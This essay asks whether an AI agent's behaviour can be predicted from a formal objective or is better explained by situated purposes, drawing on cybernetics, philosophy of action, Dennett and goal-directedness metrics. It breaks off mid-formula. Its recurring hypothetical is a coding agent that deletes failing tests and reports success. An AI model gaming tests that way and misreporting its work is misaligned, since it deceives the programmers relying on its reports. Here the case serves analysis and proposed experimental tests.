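# Can an AI agent's behaviour be predicted from a formal objective, and what would count against explaining it by purposes?

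## Two ways to explain what an AI agent does

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task over many steps, choosing each action based on the results of earlier ones. In most current agents, the actions are chosen by a large language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text, connected to tools such as a command line or a web browser. Researchers explain the behaviour of these agents in two main ways. Some explain it by an objective, which is a rule that gives every outcome a score and is stated before anyone sees the behaviour. On this view, the agent acts to maximise the score. Others explain it by a purpose, meaning what the agent does something for. They hold that the purpose forms during the task from the instructions, the surroundings and the available tools, and changes when these change. This is called a situated purpose.

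Suppose a programmer gives a coding agent a program that fails three of its forty automated tests, and tells it to "make the tests pass". The agent reads the code and tries two repairs, but neither works. It then deletes the three failing tests and reports success.

The explanation by objective is that the agent was maximising the share of tests that pass. Deleting a failing test raises that share as surely as a repair does, and takes less work. This explanation isn't specific to the one folder, so it implies that the agent will also delete tests elsewhere whenever repair is hard and it has access to the file.

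The other explanation starts from the details. The instruction mentioned the tests but not the software, the test file was writable, and after two failed repairs the agent's record was full of text about three tests that kept failing. Together, these details led the agent to form the purpose of getting rid of the tests. If the programmer had typed "fix the date function", the agent would not have formed that purpose.

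Both explanations fit the run. They disagree about runs that have not happened yet.

### How the agent works

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), Michael Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes how the company's coding agent works. The program around the model first assembles the prompt, the text that goes into the model. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder, and finally the user's request. The model answers with either a message to the user or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message to the user.

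So everything a situated explanation appeals to reaches the model as text in one growing prompt. Codex sends the whole history with each query because it does not rely on the server to store earlier queries. A purpose that lasts through a long task must therefore be in that text or in the model's weights, the numbers fixed during training.

An agent's policy is the probability that it takes each action in each situation. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, writes it as π(a | h), the probability of action a given the history h of what the agent has seen and done. Its world model is its internal picture of how actions lead to outcomes. A trajectory is the full sequence of what the agent saw, reasoned, did and got back in one run. A utility function u expresses an objective by assigning a number to each outcome or history. An agent that maximises u follows the policy that its world model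 predicts will give the highest average u across trajectories.

To predict an agent's behaviour from its objective, we also need its world model. Levine describes a pizza drone whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. The drone sets the pizza down in traffic even though there is nothing wrong with its goal.

### Three things that people call "the objective"

Much confusion about agents comes from using one word for the training reward, the scorer and the stated goal.

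The training reward is the score that engineers used to adjust the model during training. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and the training program makes the high-scoring actions more likely. Levine warns that the finished model often does not pursue that score, especially when the agent works in conditions unlike those of its training.

The scorer is the program that decides whether an agent has passed its task, and the agent may never see it. In the example, deleting tests earns full marks if the scorer counts passing tests in the folder, but fails if the scorer runs an untouched copy of all forty tests.

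The stated goal is the one given in the instructions, here that the tests pass. Identifying it takes some care because the prompt Bolin describes contains messages from several parties, with the system's and the developer's ranked above the user's.

The claim that the agent maximises its training reward, the scorer's verdict or the stated goal is in each case a hypothesis about the agent. None of the three is automatically the agent's objective in the sense defined above.

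### The case for objectives

The standard statement comes from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines a rational agent as one that, for every possible sequence of observations, picks the action with the highest expected score on a performance measure, given those observations and its built-in knowledge. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) still quotes this definition from the 2021 edition as the computer scientist's view of an agent.

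A great advantage of explaining an agent by its objective is that the explanation can be short. In principle, a table listing an action for every sequence of observations could describe any agent, but Russell and Norvig say the table for chess alone would have at least 10<sup>150</sup> entries. A short objective and a world model can replace the table, and they also cover positions that nobody has tried. A goal-based taxi given a new destination changes its turns to suit, while a taxi built from fixed rules about when to turn would need new rules.

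Another argument is mathematical. Levine sets out John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem about preferences between lotteries over outcomes. Suppose an agent can compare any two lotteries, has no circular preferences (such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), does not reverse a preference because of a tiny change in the odds, and keeps its preference when the same third lottery is mixed into both options. Then the agent's choices maximise the average value of some utility function. An agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with and less money, so competition may eliminate such agents.

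The theorem shows that a coherent agent behaves as if it had a utility function, but not that the agent contains one. Russell and Norvig say that their simple vacuum-cleaning program, which is rational by their definition, does not represent its utility function. The theorem also does not guarantee that the function will be short, or that anyone could have written it down beforehand. Levine considers the classical picture's assumption of unlimited computing power another serious drawback.

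### The case for situated purposes

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman developed the rival view at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where she studied people struggling with a photocopier and its computerised help system. The system's designers had assumed that people act by carrying out plans. Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985) begins with the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin's account of navigators from Truk in the Pacific. A European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it, whereas the Trukese navigator sets off towards an island and steers by wind, waves, stars and the sound of water on the hull. He can point to the island at any moment but cannot describe his course.

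Suchman argues that all action is fundamentally like that of the Trukese navigator, who starts with an objective and responds to conditions as they arise. People use plans to think ahead and to account for their actions afterwards, but a plan does not dictate what they do. She compares a plan to a map, which is useful only to a traveller who can also look at the terrain. She argues that explaining an action by the actor's plans and goals only restates that it was purposeful, and leaves unexplained how the person fitted the action to the circumstances. In the introduction to *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the second edition of her book, Suchman maintains that the argument holds equally well after two more decades of work on computing.

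The navigator has a fixed objective, though, even without a plan, so anyone who knew which island he was making for could predict where he would land. Suchman also claims that people often do not know in advance what state they want to bring about, and recognise it as their goal only once they have reached it. This threatens explanation by objectives, because if agents are like that, there is no objective to write down beforehand. But she was describing people, and extending the claim to language models needs its own evidence.

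Peli Grietzer goes further in *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, February 2026), arguing that rational people do not have goals and that rational AIs should not have them either. Grietzer replaces goals with practices, such as mathematics or friendship. A practice is a network of actions, habits, resources and standards for judging actions, in which good work now tends to make more good work possible. A mathematician promotes mathematics by doing it well, and bribing referees would not count as doing mathematics, even though it might spread her theorems faster. On this view, a coding agent formed by the practice of programming would leave the tests alone because deleting them is bad programming, whatever effect that has on the count.

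Grietzer defines the difference fairly exactly in a note to the essay in The Gradient, where an agent is consequentialist if the value it gives to a complete course of events hardly depends on whether it performed the particular action itself, all else being equal. For example, two runs might end with identical software, although the agent worked out the repair in one and copied it from a leaked answer key in the other. A consequentialist agent in this sense would be nearly indifferent between the two runs, while an agent devoted to the practice would not.

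Grietzer also concedes that any policy can be rewritten as a utility function, though for agents of this kind the function will look unnatural. This makes the opening claim less striking. The remaining dispute is whether a compact objective, fixed in advance and mostly about outcomes, predicts their behaviour. The essay is also largely a proposal for how to build AI, and it gives no measurements of existing agents. One reader, whose comment appears in The Gradient's *The reasonable effectiveness of virtue*, objected that the essay imposes human standards on machines from outside, when nobody yet knows what practices native to a machine would look like.

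### What "fully predicted" can mean

A forecaster might claim to predict every action an agent takes, only the probability of each action, or only the outcome the agent reaches. These predictions differ greatly in difficulty.

For most language models, random sampling rules out predicting every action. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random. A different token can lead to a different command, and the command's output becomes part of the prompt for every later step. Because small uncertainties compound, a forecaster who can name each action with 95 per cent confidence has about an 8 per cent chance of naming fifty in a row.

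Engineers can reduce the randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. But *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that an agent's score on a set of tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and that scores still varied at temperature zero. Tools and timing can also make runs differ. Fixing the seed of the random-number generator does not guarantee identical runs either. According to *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), vLLM, a program for serving language models, does not reproduce seeded runs exactly when it handles requests in batches.

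Probabilities are a more reasonable target. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran one agent three times, with identical settings, on each of 107 operations research problems. The agent solved 47 of them at least once but only 14 every time. The overall pass rate changed little between runs, so a forecaster could have predicted it closely while often being wrong about individual problems. Estimating such rates takes repeated runs, as Russell and Norvig note of any agent that randomises. Someone with the model's weights could compute the probabilities by running the model, but that would only reproduce the policy without explaining it.

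An agent's outcomes sometimes vary less between runs than the steps it takes to reach them. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests car infotainment systems. Its developers ran it five times on each of six scenarios. Runs that reached a verdict agreed with one another, and most of the variation came from runs that hit an error or a step limit first.

### Four tests

Nobody can observe an objective or a purpose directly. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) argues that the same is true of agency in general, which observers infer from patterns of behaviour over time. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the practice of treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires because that helps to predict it. It justifies the inference but doesn't settle which explanation to prefer. Four tests can help in choosing between them.

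Each explanation should be written down, with the probabilities it implies, before the new runs begin. If "maximise the share of passing tests" predicts deletions no better than the agent's average deletion rate does, that counts against the objective. It counts against the situated account if the same objective predicts equally well however the programmer words the request, because the details of the situation then add nothing. Explanations made up afterwards are too easy to produce to count as evidence. Some objective fits any behaviour, and purposes are just as easy to find. Suchman recounts an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students asked a supposed counsellor yes-or-no questions about their problems and found coherent advice in the answers, which were random.

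If we make the test file read-only, an agent that maximises passing tests should look for another way to get the same score, perhaps by changing a setting so that the failing tests never run. If it stops even though another way is available and it knows of it, that counts against the objective. If it keeps trying other ways, that counts against a purpose that arose from the file being writable, but not against one that came from the instruction. Some results count against both explanations. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If the ball is taken away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. It is following a routine, which neither an objective nor a sensitivity to circumstances explains.

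One test is to change something in the agent's surroundings that doesn't affect the score of any outcome, such as the wording of a comment in the code, and see whether the agent still pursues the same end. If the end changes, the explanation by a fixed objective fails. If it stays the same across many such changes, the situated account fails. The experimenter has to compare ends rather than actions, because a maximiser will also act differently when a change opens a better route to the same end. Surroundings can also make an agent seem more purposeful than it is. Levine imagines wiring a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, so that whenever the room cools, the thermostat makes it colder. It had kept the room warm only because it was wired to a heater.

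**A changed belief.** This test changes what the agent believes but not its surroundings. Suppose an honest repair passes 70 per cent of the time, and deleting the tests always passes unless someone is keeping a hidden copy, in which case it always fails. An agent that cares only about passing should delete the tests while it thinks a hidden copy is less than 30 per cent likely, and repair the code above that. If evidence raises its estimate well above 30 per cent and it still deletes the tests, the objective has failed to predict its behaviour. If it switches to repair at around 30 per cent, the old objective and the new belief explain the change, so there is no need to suppose that it formed a new purpose. As Levine points out, the same behaviour is compatible with many pairings of goal and world model, so the test works only when other evidence has established one of them. The agent's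 belief must also actually change, since an agent may read a statement without believing it.

Tests of the two explanations could support both. Training might leave an agent with a stable tendency to do whatever its latest instruction seems to demand. Someone could write that tendency as a formal objective and use it to predict how often such agents delete software tests over thousands of tasks. In any one run, what the instruction seems to demand would still depend on its wording, the open file and the two failed repairs, so the agent's purpose in removing three particular tests would be situated.

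## The homing torpedo: an early dispute over machines and purpose

In the 1940s, engineers and philosophers debated whether a predictable machine can have a purpose. One of their main examples was a torpedo that finds its own target.

In a simple design, the torpedo has a microphone on each side of its nose. If the ship lies to the left, its propellers sound louder in the left microphone, and the difference in loudness turns the rudder to the left. The difference shrinks as the torpedo turns, and the rudder straightens once the torpedo points at the ship. If the ship changes course, the difference returns and the torpedo turns again. Engineers call this negative feedback, in which the gap between a machine's present state and its target state causes a movement that closes the gap.

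The correction has to be the right size. Suppose the torpedo points 10 degrees to one side of the ship, and each correction turns it back by g times the current error. Each correction then multiplies the error by 1 − g. With g = 0.5, the error goes from 10 degrees to 5 and then to 2.5. With g = 1.5, the torpedo overshoots by less each time, and the errors are 10, −5 and 2.5, where the minus sign means the other side of the ship. With g = 2.5, the errors are 10, −15 and 22.5, and the torpedo swings wider each time until it misses.

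In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow compared this growing swing to a symptom of damage to the cerebellum. A patient with such damage looks normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand shakes harder the closer it gets to his mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control such feedback. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

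### Why they called the torpedo purposeful

Rosenblueth and colleagues viewed behaviour from the outside and defined it as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For the torpedo, that condition is contact with the ship.

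They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but thought the concept of purpose too useful to drop. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses a purpose without choosing which muscles to contract or in what order.

A designer's purpose was not enough to make a machine purposeful. People build clocks for a reason, but a clock's hands do not move towards any particular final position. A gun serves a purpose when someone aims it, but it works just as well when fired at random. The homing torpedo differs from both because seeking the target is part of how it works.

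They arrived at the torpedo's place by dividing behaviour in two, four times over:

| What they divided | One class | The other class |
|---|---|---|
| All behaviour | Active: the object supplies the energy | Passive: a thrown object, or a soaring bird |
| Active behaviour | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Random: behaviour with no goal |
| Purposeful behaviour | With feedback, which they called "teleological": a machine that follows a moving light | Without feedback: a snake that strikes too fast to correct its aim |
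| Behaviour with feedback | Predictive: a cat that runs to where the mouse is going to be | Non-predictive: an amoeba that follows a source |

They also ranked predictive behaviour by how many paths the agent has to forecast. The cat forecasts only the mouse's path, whereas a person throwing a stone at a moving target has to forecast both the target's path and the stone's. The essay also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, which makes it hard to see how the snake's strike could be purposeful.

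The word "teleological" had a bad reputation because it seemed to require causes that come after their effects, as if the explosion at the end of the run had made the torpedo turn a minute earlier. Feedback removes this difficulty because the rudder turns in response to sound that has already reached the microphones. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore saw no conflict between purpose and determinism. By their definition, the torpedo would still be purposeful even if an engineer could calculate every movement of its rudder in advance.

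### Too many purposes, and targets that are not there

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that these definitions are too broad. If behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, an object that stays still is behaving whenever things move around it. The definition of a goal depends on the word "correlation", which Rosenblueth and colleagues never define. In ordinary use, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. A clockwork train that runs down next to a chair supplies its own energy and ends in a definite spatial relation to the chair, so on this reading it was seeking the chair. Rosenblueth and colleagues would answer, as they did about the clock, that the train wasn't striving towards the chair, but this answer relies on the idea of striving, which their definition was supposed to explain.

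In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor, who they said had emphatically objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, recalls an example from the reply in which a weapon turns out to be organised so as to kill innocent people, whatever its designer intended. If this can happen, knowing what someone built a machine to do is not enough to determine its goal.

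A harder problem is that feedback requires signals from the goal, and sometimes the goal does not exist. In 1963 the philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. If the hole is empty, no mouse can be causing the cat to crouch. Similarly, a torpedo that steers by sound can chase a decoy when there is no ship for miles. No ship is guiding it, so whatever makes a ship its goal must lie elsewhere, perhaps in how the torpedo is built or in what it would do if a ship were there.

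Scheffler saw that this leaves it unclear which goal the cat has. Its crouching fits the hypothesis that it is waiting for a mouse, but it would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared. The torpedo chasing the decoy might have ships as its goal, or just loud noises, and nobody could tell which by watching that one run. Some philosophers have proposed that a system's goal is whatever it represents internally as its goal. Tugby objects that simple goal-directed systems do not seem to have such representations.

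### Nagel's account

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel looked for a system's goal in how the system is organised, and described two signs of goal-directedness. The first is persistence, which means that the system compensates, within limits, for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from its goal. The second is plasticity, which means that the system can reach the same goal from different starting points or by different routes. A homing torpedo shows both, and so does the body's control of water in the blood. When the concentration moves away from about 90 per cent, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it, until the concentration returns to that level.

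A marble in a bowl also shows both signs, since it rolls to the bottom from wherever it is released and rolls back if nudged. Nagel therefore added that the forces that disturb a goal-directed system and the forces that restore it must be able to vary independently, except where the system itself links them. One of his examples was the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine with spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up, reducing the steam supply. If an engineer disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any position of the arms, so the link between them comes from how the parts are connected and not from a law of nature. The torpedo also passes this test, because cutting the wire between the microphones and the rudder allows sound from any direction to occur with any rudder angle.

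Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, considers several versions of this condition and finds that none works. If a goal-directed system must have at least two independent variables, then a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because gravity acts on it while the temperature changes its length. Requiring two independent restoring forces still lets in a steel pendulum over a magnet, because both gravity and the magnet pull it back. The version with the governor fails because smashing the bowl also breaks the link between pushing the marble and its rolling back, so the marble in its bowl meets the condition as well as the governor does. Bedau concludes that the approach fails because it tries to describe goals without reference to value, meaning whether the end is good.

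That conclusion is about definitions, so persistence and plasticity could still be good evidence of a goal even if some pendulums have them. Fever, for example, is good evidence of an infection even though it has other causes.

Tugby makes a similar point about a popular answer to Scheffler, which is that the cat is after a mouse because it would have caught a mouse if one had appeared. But suppose that its owner would have offered it salmon at that moment, and that the cat would have turned to the salmon. Then it would not have caught the mouse, although it was waiting for one. Adding "unless something interferes" doesn't help, because nobody can list everything that might interfere, and if interference just means whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, the claim is empty.

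Tugby suggests that being directed at a goal may be a real property of the cat, and that this property makes such statements about what the cat would have done true when nothing interferes. Their truth would then be a sign that the cat has a goal, rather than what having a goal consists in. An experimenter can work with such signs without a perfect definition of a goal. Moving the ship and watching whether the torpedo follows is informative, provided the experimenter also checks for obvious interference, such as a jammed rudder.

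### Malcolm's argument that mechanism excludes purpose

Charles Taylor (not Richard Taylor) thought evidence could disprove explanations by purpose. In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), he held that to explain an action by a purpose is to claim that it happened because the goal required it. He thought investigation had to determine whether human behaviour follows that pattern or follows laws that don't involve goals, and that the evidence did not yet settle the question. If a mechanical law explained the same behaviour, it would take precedence over the explanation by purpose because it would be more basic.

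Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, drew on Taylor's book to argue that a complete account of the brain would leave no room for purposes. He defined mechanism as the view that a theory of the nervous system could explain and predict every movement of a human body except those caused by outside forces. His example is a man who climbs a ladder to get his hat, which the wind has blown onto the roof.

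The everyday explanation relies on a general principle. If a man wants his hat back and believes he must climb a ladder to get it, he will climb, provided that nothing stands in the way. Malcolm points out that no experiment could refute this. If nothing stood in the way and the man still did not climb, we would conclude that he did not want the hat. The principle is true because of what "want" means, whereas a law connecting a state of the brain to a movement of the legs could have been false. Malcolm concludes that brain science could neither disprove the principle nor supply a deeper law on which it depends. It could at most show that the principle never applies to anyone.

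Malcolm then argues that mechanism would have this result. Suppose the state of the man's nervous system was sufficient for every movement he made on the ladder. Then, according to Malcolm, he would have gone up in the same way even if he had not intended to get his hat. A cause has to make a difference to its effect, so the intention was not a cause. Since mechanism covers all human movements, no intention ever causes any of them. But it makes no sense to credit people with intentions that never affect what they do, so if mechanism is true, nobody has intentions.

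Asserting something is an intentional act, so anyone who asserts that mechanism is true provides a counterexample to it. Malcolm added that this paradox does not show that mechanism is false, only that nobody can consistently assert it.

The weak point is the claim that the man would have climbed anyway. An engineer can explain every turn of a homing torpedo by the voltages in its circuits. But if the torpedo had not been homing on the ship, its circuits or voltages would have been different, and it might not have made the same turns. Likewise, if the man had not wanted his hat, his brain would have been in a different state, and he would have stayed on the ground. Jaegwon Kim's *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* (1993) recounts that the philosopher Alvin Goldman answered Malcolm almost at once, arguing that the same action can have both a physiological explanation and an explanation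 by reasons.

Malcolm had foreseen replies of this kind. One was that the intention is the brain state itself. He thought this meaningless, because scientists would then have to look for the intention's location in the head. Another was that the brain state causes both the intention and the climbing. Malcolm objected that intending and doing would then be linked only as a matter of fact, so we could imagine a world in which everybody always did the opposite of what they intended, which he thought absurd.

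The torpedo suggests an answer to that objection. Steering towards ships is part of what "homing" means, so a circuit that always steered away from them would not be a homing circuit, however it was wired. Yet each turn the torpedo makes has a complete electrical explanation. Similarly, a brain state might count as an intention to climb only because it normally leads to climbing. The intention would then be linked in meaning to climbing, as Malcolm insists, and the climbing could still have a complete physical explanation. It is debatable whether this account fits human intentions as well as it fits circuits, but it is enough to block the inference that behaviour with a complete physical explanation has no purpose.

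Malcolm admitted in a postscript that he had not really proved the two kinds of explanation incompatible, and hoped that someone would write a convincing defence of the opposite view. Charles Taylor, in *How is mechanism conceivable?*, asked whether an account of behaviour in terms of the nervous system has to be mechanist.

Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Malcolm's Argument*, a set of course notes, applies Malcolm's reasoning to machines. Everything a machine does has a complete mechanical explanation, so on Malcolm's premises no machine can act autonomously. This relies on the same step as the original argument, from a complete mechanical explanation to a lack of autonomy, and if that step were sound it would count equally against any person whose brain obeys physical laws. The machine version looks more damaging because we have a complete wiring diagram of a torpedo but no complete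 theory of the brain.

### Dennett on when a purpose is worth attributing

If both kinds of explanation can be true together, we still need to know when to explain behaviour by purposes. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three ways a chess player could predict a computer opponent's next move. She could trace the electric currents through the machine, which is the physical stance. She could work through its program, assuming that it runs as designed, which is the design stance. Or she could take the intentional stance and work out the best move for it, given the aims and rules of chess and the information it has. The best chess computers of 1971 were too complicated for even their designers to predict from the program, so an opponent's best hope was to treat them as rational players. Predictions made this way fail if the opponent is wrong about the computer's goals or information,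 or if no single move is best.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, made the stronger claim that anything really does have beliefs and desires if this method gives many reliable predictions of its behaviour. One objection is that a lectern would then have them, since "it wants to stay where it is" predicts its behaviour perfectly. According to *Dennett and the Intentional Stance*, he answered by requiring that the method be needed for the prediction. It isn't needed for the lectern, because ordinary physics predicts the lectern's behaviour just as well.

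That answer seems to make purposes depend on how clever the observer is. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything humans do from physics alone, without needing to mention a purpose. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes his reply, in which a stockbroker decides to order 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials, but if that is all they see, they miss that he would have placed the same order with a different telephone or in different words. These physically different events are all ways of buying the shares. Dennett holds that this pattern is objective but visible only to someone who thinks in terms of what the broker wants.

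Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher broadly sympathetic to Dennett, sets a stricter standard. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he considers a thermostat that "does what it can" to keep a room near 68 degrees. We can describe the same behaviour without mentioning a goal by saying that its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett contrasts this with an animal that looks for food in many different ways, prompted by different senses. No single chemical mechanism covers all of these and nothing else the animal does, so only the goal unites them.

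By this standard, explaining the torpedo with two microphones does not require a purpose. "The rudder turns towards the louder side" is as short as "it is trying to hit the ship", and predicts the torpedo's course better when there is a decoy in the water. If a torpedo could also see the ship and follow its wake, and switched methods when one stopped working, no short rule about microphones would cover what it did, but "it is trying to hit the ship" still would. Bennett's standard thus gives most weight to what Nagel called plasticity.

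### If a formula predicted everything

A formula might predict everything a machine does. Whether it also shows that the machine has no purpose depends on what the formula contains. If it is "turn so as to reduce the distance to the ship", it includes the goal, and its success is evidence for a purpose. If it is a calculation of every voltage in the torpedo, it explains how the torpedo reaches the ship but leaves open whether reaching the ship was its goal. The serious challenge to explaining the machine by a purpose is a short rule, such as the one about the louder side, that includes no goal and predicts the machine's behaviour at least as well. Charles Taylor thought that a mechanical law would prove the better explanation in such a case.

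The rule also has to hold in new conditions. If a crew fires two well-aimed torpedoes at an anchored ship, one locked on a fixed heading and the other homing, both run straight and hit. "It goes straight ahead" predicts both runs completely, but if the ship had been moving, only the homing torpedo would have turned. Perfectly predicting a recorded run therefore cannot show whether a machine had a purpose. To find out, someone has to change the surroundings, as in the tests proposed earlier for the coding agent.

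An objective is a formula that refers to an end. Even if an objective had predicted everything the coding agent did, the agent could still have acted for a purpose, which would probably have been to raise the score. Whether the agent brought that purpose to the task or formed it there is a separate question, and changing the request would help answer it.

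## The mouse and the cheese: calculating how well an objective predicts behaviour

Researchers can calculate how well an objective predicts an agent's behaviour. A common example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. In each run, an experimenter puts cheese in the left or right square with equal chance. The mouse sees the cheese and moves one square left or right. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to define a score for how well an objective accounts for what an agent does. Working through the example from an objective to behaviour, and then back, helps explain the score's design.

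### From an objective to behaviour

Let the mouse's utility function U be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. When the cheese is on the left, moving left is worth +1 and moving right is worth −1, so a mouse that maximises U goes left. When the cheese is on the right, it goes right. The prediction covers every run, including those nobody has carried out.

Full prediction of this kind requires four things:

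- The objective must be the right one. If the mouse always goes to the left square because it is darker there, U will be wrong in about half the runs.
- We must know the mouse's world model. If the mouse sees the cheese in a mirror without realising it, it will go the wrong way every time, although it wants the cheese.
- The mouse must optimise perfectly. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows where it is may still turn the wrong way in one run out of five.
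- There must be a single best action. If the experimenter puts cheese on both sides, both moves are worth +1, and U gives no hint of which one the mouse will choose, even if this mouse always turns left in such cases.

U can predict the mouse's behaviour perfectly even when two of the four conditions fail, because the failures can cancel out. Suppose the mouse dislikes cheese and the mirror fools it about where the cheese is. It runs away from where the cheese seems to be and so reaches the cheese every time, as U predicts.

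Few real agents meet all of them. *Goal-directedness*, an essay on explaining behaviour by goals, describes a wasp that gets caught in a trap baited with sugar water. If an explanation can include only a goal, "the wasp wants to end up in the trap" predicts the wasp's flight better than "the wasp wants sugar". Similarly, a chess player that loses most of its games against a stronger opponent looks as if it were trying to lose. The essay therefore adds the agent's limits to the explanation, such as how far ahead it can search, what it can observe and what it wrongly believes. Once we add that the wasp cannot recognise a trap, wanting sugar predicts the flight just as well. But each added limit makes the explanation longer, and the essay penalises longer explanations because otherwise someone could defend any goal by inventing a suitable limit.

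### From behaviour back to an objective

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for the reward that explains it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began by describing all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. There are too many to single out one explanation. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, a reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, because it makes every move equally good. It fits a mouse that runs to the cheese, a mouse that avoids it and a mouse that wanders at random, so it doesn't predict what the mouse will do. Any other constant reward has the same defect. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the observed action beats the alternatives by a wide margin, and penalised complicated rewards.

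The penalty matters because a wide margin is easy to arrange. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out, as others had before him, that any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. Suppose that in four runs the mouse went left, left, right and left. A utility function could give 1 point whenever the mouse does exactly what it did at that stage of its history, and 0 otherwise. The mouse collected every available point, so it maximises this function perfectly. The same method works for a creature that only twitches, and even for an agent whose circular preferences lead it to make a losing series of trades, since a utility function can give points for exactly those trades.

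So "the mouse maximises some utility function" is true of every mouse and rules nothing out. The claim becomes informative when we restrict what the function may depend on. If it may depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are three possibilities: the mouse prefers getting it, prefers not getting it, or is indifferent. A mouse that always turns left gets the cheese half the time, which fits only indifference, and that is the zero reward again. If we exclude indifference because it predicts nothing, none of the remaining utility functions fits the left-turning mouse.

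Shah was arguing against the claim that any sufficiently intelligent machine must pursue goals because its preferences will be coherent. Katja Grace replied in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence still pushes agents towards pursuing goals, even if it proves nothing about any particular agent. That pressure would be a reason to expect heavily trained agents to have compact objectives, but someone would still have to work out a particular agent's objective and check it against the agent's behaviour.

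That task gets harder once we allow that the mouse may be bad at getting what it wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that we can't separate an agent's preferences from its irrationality by observing its behaviour alone. A mouse that goes to the cheese every time may want cheese and always choose its best move, hate cheese and always choose its worst move, or want nothing and have a reflex that carries it towards cheese. All three accounts predict the same moves. Choosing the simplest account doesn't tell us which is right, because the second differs from the first by only two minus signs, and the reflex is at least as simple as either.

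The perverse mouse isn't a problem for forecasting, because it will do whatever the sensible mouse does in any conditions, as long as both signs flip together. But it matters for explanation, because only the sensible mouse goes left in order to get the cheese.

Partial irrationality can also spoil forecasts. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese in 80 per cent of runs. It may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Or it may be distracted in 40 per cent of runs and then move at random, which also gives 80 per cent (60 per cent when attentive, plus half of the remaining 40). If the experimenter doubles the value of the cheese, the distracted mouse stays at 80 per cent, while the mouse that responds to the stakes improves to about 94 per cent under a standard model of such mistakes. The original runs fit both accounts equally well, so a forecaster has to assume one or run the experiment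 with more valuable cheese.

Because of these difficulties, the forecaster must fix the objective in advance, as in the tests proposed for the coding agent, and the objective must be simpler than the record it explains. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) credits Laurent Orseau and co-workers with a definition based on the second requirement, in which an agent is a system whose behaviour an objective can compress.

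We can measure the saving in bits. If we already know where the cheese was in each run, recording the mouse's moves over 100 runs takes 100 bits, one yes-or-no answer per move. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, a short rule replaces all 100 bits. If it does so in only 80 runs, we still need about 72 bits to record which runs were the exceptions, so the rule saves only 28. An objective that takes more than 28 bits to write down therefore uses more bits than it saves, and at the 8 bits per letter of ordinary computer text, 28 bits is only enough for three letters. After 1,000 runs at the same rate, the saving is about 278 bits, enough for a phrase of some 35 letters. Shah's function never saves anything, because it contains the whole record.

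Kenton and colleagues object that a policy as simple as the mouse's already has a very short description, which an objective cannot improve on. This is true, since "it wants the cheese" is about as long as "it moves towards the cheese". The objective becomes useful in a large maze, where the mouse might need a different series of turns from every starting point and "it wants the cheese" would cover them all.

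### Scoring the prediction

MacDermott and colleagues call their score maximum entropy goal-directedness. It quantifies Dennett's intentional stance by comparing the real mouse with a model mouse that pursues U with some degree of competence.

For each level of success that a mouse could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. "Entropy" measures randomness, and choosing the policy with the most of it avoids building in any assumption about the mouse beyond how well it does. In a single choice like this one, the model mouse makes move d in situation s with probability

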